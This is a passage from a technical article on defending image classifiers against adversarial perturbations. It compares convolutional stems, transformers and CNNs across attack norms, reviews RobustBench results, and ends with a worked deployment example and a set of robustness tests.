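The stem never lowered robust accuracy in the norm used for training. It helped transformers most, by 1.6 to 4 points, and made almost no difference to the larger ConvNeXt models. It often improved accuracy under ℓ2 attacks much more, by over 10 points for all three small networks. Accuracy fell only under ℓ1 attacks on ViT-M and ViT-B, and only slightly.

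These pairs are not perfectly matched. Singh and colleagues started adversarial training from networks that had already been trained on ImageNet in the standard way. No such networks existed with the new stems, so they added a randomly initialized stem to an existing network and gave it 100 more passes of standard training. Those extra passes may explain some of the gain. Training from random weights avoids this problem, and the stem still raised ViT-S's accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 31.8% to 34.4% and ConvNeXt-T's accuracy under ℓ2 attacks from 28.9% to 40.2%. Singh and colleagues also tested the reverse change on InternImage, which comes with a convolutional stem. Replacing that stem with a patch embedding left ℓ∞ robustness unchanged and reduced robustness to attacks in the other two norms.

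The advice to avoid convolution therefore doesn't apply to adversarial training, at least for a light stem. Amplifying faint patterns probably no longer lowers the loss once the training attack overwrites them. The stem still makes the first layer easier to train, which is why Singh and colleagues tried it. They don't explain why the benefit is so large against attacks in norms not used in training. The comparison didn't include a heavy front end, such as the ResNet-50 in Shao and colleagues' hybrid, so it doesn't show that every hybrid is suitable for adversarial training.

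### Rankings in other norms

An attacker can use a different norm from the one the defender trained against. Liu, Tang and colleagues (2022), in *Exploring the Relationship between Architectural Design and Adversarially Robust Generalization*, trained 20 architectures on CIFAR-10 against ℓ∞ attacks at 8/255, using the same optimiser and augmentation for all of them. They then attacked each network in three norms. The table shows six of the networks. In the last column, an image counts only if the network classifies it correctly under every attack.

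| Network | Type | Clean | ℓ∞, AutoAttack | ℓ2, PGD | ℓ1, PGD | Worst case |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PVTv2 | Transformer | 76.0% | 38.2% | 35.8% | 46.1% | 33.5% |
| CoAtNet | Hybrid | 77.7% | 39.9% | 33.8% | 42.3% | 32.2% |
| ViT | Transformer | 78.8% | 38.0% | 30.9% | 39.3% | 29.2% |
| WideResNet | CNN | 89.5% | 44.1% | 22.6% | 23.7% | 20.9% |
| ResNet | CNN | 87.9% | 45.4% | 17.5% | 15.9% | 14.3% |
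| CvT | Hybrid | 73.8% | 33.7% | 12.8% | 9.3% | 8.8% |

The CNNs perform best on clean images and under the attack they were trained against, but fall far behind under the other two attacks. The hybrids rank both near the top and at the very bottom, so a designer can predict almost nothing about a network's performance from the fact that it combines convolution and attention.

Patch size may matter more than the choice between attention and convolution. When Liu, Tang and colleagues shrank the patches of PVTv2 from 4 pixels to 1, clean accuracy rose from 76.0% to 87.5% and accuracy under ℓ∞ attacks from 38.2% to 46.6%, but accuracy fell from 35.8% to 23.5% under ℓ2 attacks and from 46.1% to 24.8% under ℓ1 attacks. With one-pixel patches, the transformer therefore has almost the same profile as the WideResNet. Smaller patches also made ViT less robust to ℓ1 and ℓ2 attacks. One possible reason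 is that a larger patch spreads the effect of a few strongly altered pixels over more of the input. A change to a single pixel contains every frequency in equal strength, so ignoring one frequency band isn't enough to protect a network against it.

The paper's explanation is that attention layers have sparser weights, meaning more weights are close to zero, and it derives a bound on the error under attack that is lower for sparse weights. The experiments support this only weakly. Pushing a ResNet towards sparse weights improved its worst-case accuracy by about 2 points, while the gap to the best transformers is almost 20 points. Replacing convolution with attention in three of CoAtNet's four stages raised worst-case accuracy from 27.6% to 30.3% but lowered clean accuracy from 79.1% to 74.3%.

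The gap also depends on the budgets and the data. The ℓ2 budget in this experiment was 1.5, three times the usual one for CIFAR-10. At the usual 0.5, Huang, Chen and Lin report 72.0% for ViT-B/2, a transformer with 2-pixel patches, and 69.8% for WideResNet-70-16. Both networks were trained on the same 50 million synthetic images for the same number of passes. On ImageNet, Liu, Tang and colleagues found that ViT's worst-case lead over ResNet shrank to 5 points. Still, transformers come out ahead fairly consistently. Huang, Chen and Lin's plain transformers also beat ConvNeXt-B on ImageNet by 7 to 13 points under ℓ2 attacks, although the two designs were close under ℓ∞ attacks.

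### The most robust classifiers

*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues) ranks classifiers by the lowest robust accuracy that AutoAttack or any other known attack has produced. According to Bunzel, the newest model on the leaderboard as of July 2026 dates from 2024, so the table below also includes a more recent result from Huang, Chen and Lin. The perturbation budget is 8/255 for CIFAR-10 and 4/255 for ImageNet.

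| Dataset | Network | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 | 93.7% | 73.7% |
| CIFAR-10 | WideResNet-94-16 with MeanSparse | 93.6% | 73.1% |
| CIFAR-10 | ViT-B/2 with diffusion features | 95.1% | 72.0% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L with MIMIR pretraining | 78.6% | 59.7% |
| ImageNet | Swin-L from ARES-Bench | 78.9% | 59.6% |
| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L from ARES-Bench | 78.0% | 58.5% |
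| ImageNet | ConvNeXt-L with a convolutional stem | 77.0% | 57.7% |

The two numbers in a WideResNet's name are its depth in layers and its width relative to a basic ResNet. MeanSparse is a post-training step that removes small variations from a network's features. Bunzel reports 75.3% accuracy under AutoAttack for the MeanSparse network, which would make it the record holder, but the leaderboard lists 73.1%, probably because another attack lowered its accuracy further. The two sources differ in the same way on ImageNet, where Bunzel reports 62.1% for the MeanSparse version of Swin-L and the leaderboard lists 58.9%.

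The top CIFAR-10 models were all trained on images from diffusion models, whereas 29 of the 30 robust ImageNet models that Bunzel lists used no extra training data. RobustBench doesn't list training computation, but Singh and colleagues give enough detail for a rough comparison. One pass over the training data with two attack steps takes about as much computation as three ordinary passes, and one with three steps takes about as much as four. Their ConvNeXt-B with a stem reached 54.4% robust accuracy with computation equivalent to 150 ordinary passes, 56.1% with 750 and 56.3% with 1,000. The ARES-Bench Swin-B, at 56.2% on the same leaderboard, took about 1,200.

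Robust models are still less accurate on clean images than standard ones. Bunzel compared robust and standard models with exactly the same architecture, where published figures existed. On average, the robust models' clean accuracy was 7.9 points lower on CIFAR-10 at 8/255, 14.0 points lower on CIFAR-100 and 8.5 points lower on ImageNet. For the ℓ2 budget of 0.5 on CIFAR-10, it was 4.0 points lower on average.

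### Architecture, size and data

RobustBench includes the same network, WideResNet-70-16, with several training sets:

| Extra training data | Clean | Robust |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.3% | 57.1% |
| Additional images | 91.1% | 65.9% |
| 100 million generated images | 88.7% | 66.1% |
| 50 million images from a better generator | 93.3% | 70.7% |

Training methods also improved between these entries, so the 13.6-point gain isn't due to data alone. But the first two rows come from the same paper, where the extra images added almost 9 points. The last two rows suggest that the quality of generated images matters more than their number.

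Network size has a smaller effect, and the gains level off as networks grow. In one series of leaderboard entries trained with the same kind of generated data, robust accuracy was 56.7% for ResNet-18, 60.7% for WideResNet-28-10, 64.2% for WideResNet-70-16 and 64.6% for WideResNet-106-16. WideResNet-70-16 gains 3.5 points over WideResNet-28-10 with about seven times as many weights, while WideResNet-106-16 gains only another 0.4 points with about 50% more weights than WideResNet-70-16.

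Croce and colleagues list two networks from a scaling-law study by Bartoldson and colleagues. The smaller, WideResNet-82-8, reached 71.6% robust accuracy. It has roughly 30% as many weights as WideResNet-70-16 and is nearly a point more robust, so the older network was larger than it needed to be. The larger network from the study holds the record. It has more than four times as many weights as WideResNet-82-8 and is 2.1 points more robust.

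The choice of architecture matters least on CIFAR-10. With 50 million generated images and equal numbers of passes, robust accuracy was 70.7% for WideResNet-70-16, 71.1% for a version with a redesigned layout, and 71.3% for ViT-B/2. ViT-B/2 was also a percentage point more accurate on clean images. For a designer who can generate good training images, doing so is a better first step than comparing architectures.

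On ImageNet, the architecture matters more. In ARES-Bench, ConvNeXt-S was 7.6 points more robust than the slightly larger ResNet-152. Moving from the small to the large version added 5.8 points for ConvNeXt and 6.7 for Swin. In Huang, Chen and Lin's experiments, 4 million synthetic images added 4.9 points for ConvNeXt-B and 3.3 for ViT-B/16. These effects are similar in size. An old CNN is a poor choice, but among recent designs the training recipe, the model size and the data can each matter more than the architecture.

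### A worked example

Suppose a service sorts 224 × 224 photographs into 1,000 classes and can run a network of about 90 million parameters. An attacker knows the network and can change each pixel value by up to 4/255.

The service should first check that it needs a robust network at all. In ARES-Bench, ConvNeXt-B had 83.8% clean accuracy with standard training and 77.1% with adversarial training. RobustBench gives the second version 55.8% robust accuracy, and a standard network would have about 0% at this budget. If a share q of the images is under attack, adversarial training reduces the total number of errors when

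55.8 · q > 6.7 · (1 − q),

which means when q is above about 11%. That treats all errors as equally costly. If a mistake on an attacked image does ten times as much harm as an ordinary one, the threshold falls to about 1%.

If the answer is yes, adversarial training has the strongest evidence, since no other method in this comparison reaches useful accuracy at 4/255. Training should start from a network that already classifies ImageNet well. Singh and colleagues found that this raised robust accuracy by 4.5 to 10 points and allowed heavy augmentation from the first pass. But Liu, Dong and colleagues gained almost nothing from pretraining on a larger version of ImageNet, and starting ViT-B from CLIP lowered its robust accuracy from 49.7% to 42.8%.

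Next comes the network. A convolutional stem has direct evidence under adversarial training, and both main candidates have been trained with one for 250 passes:

| Network with stem | Clean | ℓ∞, 4/255 | ℓ2, 2 | ℓ1, 75 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-B | 75.9% | 56.1% | 49.1% | 23.3% |
| ViT-B | 76.3% | 54.7% | 56.3% | 32.1% |

ConvNeXt-B is 1.5 points better against the stated ℓ∞ attack, which is close to the sampling error for 5,000 images. ViT-B is 7.2 points better under ℓ2 attacks. If attackers used only these two norms, ViT-B would have the higher average accuracy once more than about one attack in six used ℓ2. Few services can rule that out, so ViT-B with a stem is the better choice. A service with a firm reason to expect only ℓ∞ attacks could choose ConvNeXt-B.

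Both networks already use GELU, a smooth activation. Good evidence supports using smooth activations in adversarial training, both from the ResNet-50 experiment of Bai, Mei and colleagues and from earlier work on ImageNet and CIFAR-10 that Singh and colleagues cite. Older CNNs that use ReLU should use a smooth activation instead.

Enlarging the test images to 256 × 256 pixels also improves accuracy and requires no retraining. It raised ViT-B with a stem to 76.6% clean and 55.8% robust accuracy, even though the larger input gives an ℓ∞ attacker more values to change. Synthetic images would probably add a few more points.

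The first version should not include a fixed low-pass filter, because the evidence for such filters is weak. The frequency modules tested inside adversarially trained CNNs brought only small gains. The service could test either one later by comparing the same network with and without it.

If the budget were 8/255 instead, the service could continue training at that budget. After 25 passes of this extra training, ConvNeXt-B with a stem had 33.2% robust accuracy at 8/255 and 71.7% clean accuracy, compared with 30.4% and 75.9% without it. The extra training therefore raised robust accuracy by about 3 points and lowered clean accuracy by about 4. Robust accuracy is low either way, and the service may do better to limit what an attacker can submit.

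### Tests before deployment

The finished classifier needs four kinds of test, with any preprocessing included in the attack.

- **AutoAttack at the real budget.** With 5,000 images, the sampling error is about 1.4 points either way. The test should also cover smaller and larger budgets, because rankings can change. In ARES-Bench, a ResNet-152 trained at 16/255 was less robust at 4/255 than one trained at 4/255, and more robust at 8/255. If the classifier uses randomness, steps without useful gradients or an optimisation loop, AutoAttack isn't enough, and someone has to design an attack for that particular defence. RobustBench excludes such defences for this reason.
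- **Other norms.** ℓ2 at 2 and ℓ1 at 75 allow comparison with published ImageNet results. A network that does well only in the ℓ∞ norm may have adapted too closely to its training attack.
- **Band-limited attacks in low and high bands.** The attacker should optimise each perturbation within its band and keep it within the budget. Testing only high frequencies would miss the low ones, where adversarially trained networks tend to be most sensitive. If either attack does more damage than the unrestricted one, the AutoAttack figure is too high.
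- **Fog and low contrast.** These need no attacker. In a demonstration by Croce and colleagues on 1,000 CIFAR-10 images with the most severe fog, a standard network classified 74.4% correctly, and three adversarially trained ones between 22.0% and 38.8%. A service that handles outdoor photographs could lose more to the weather than to attackers.
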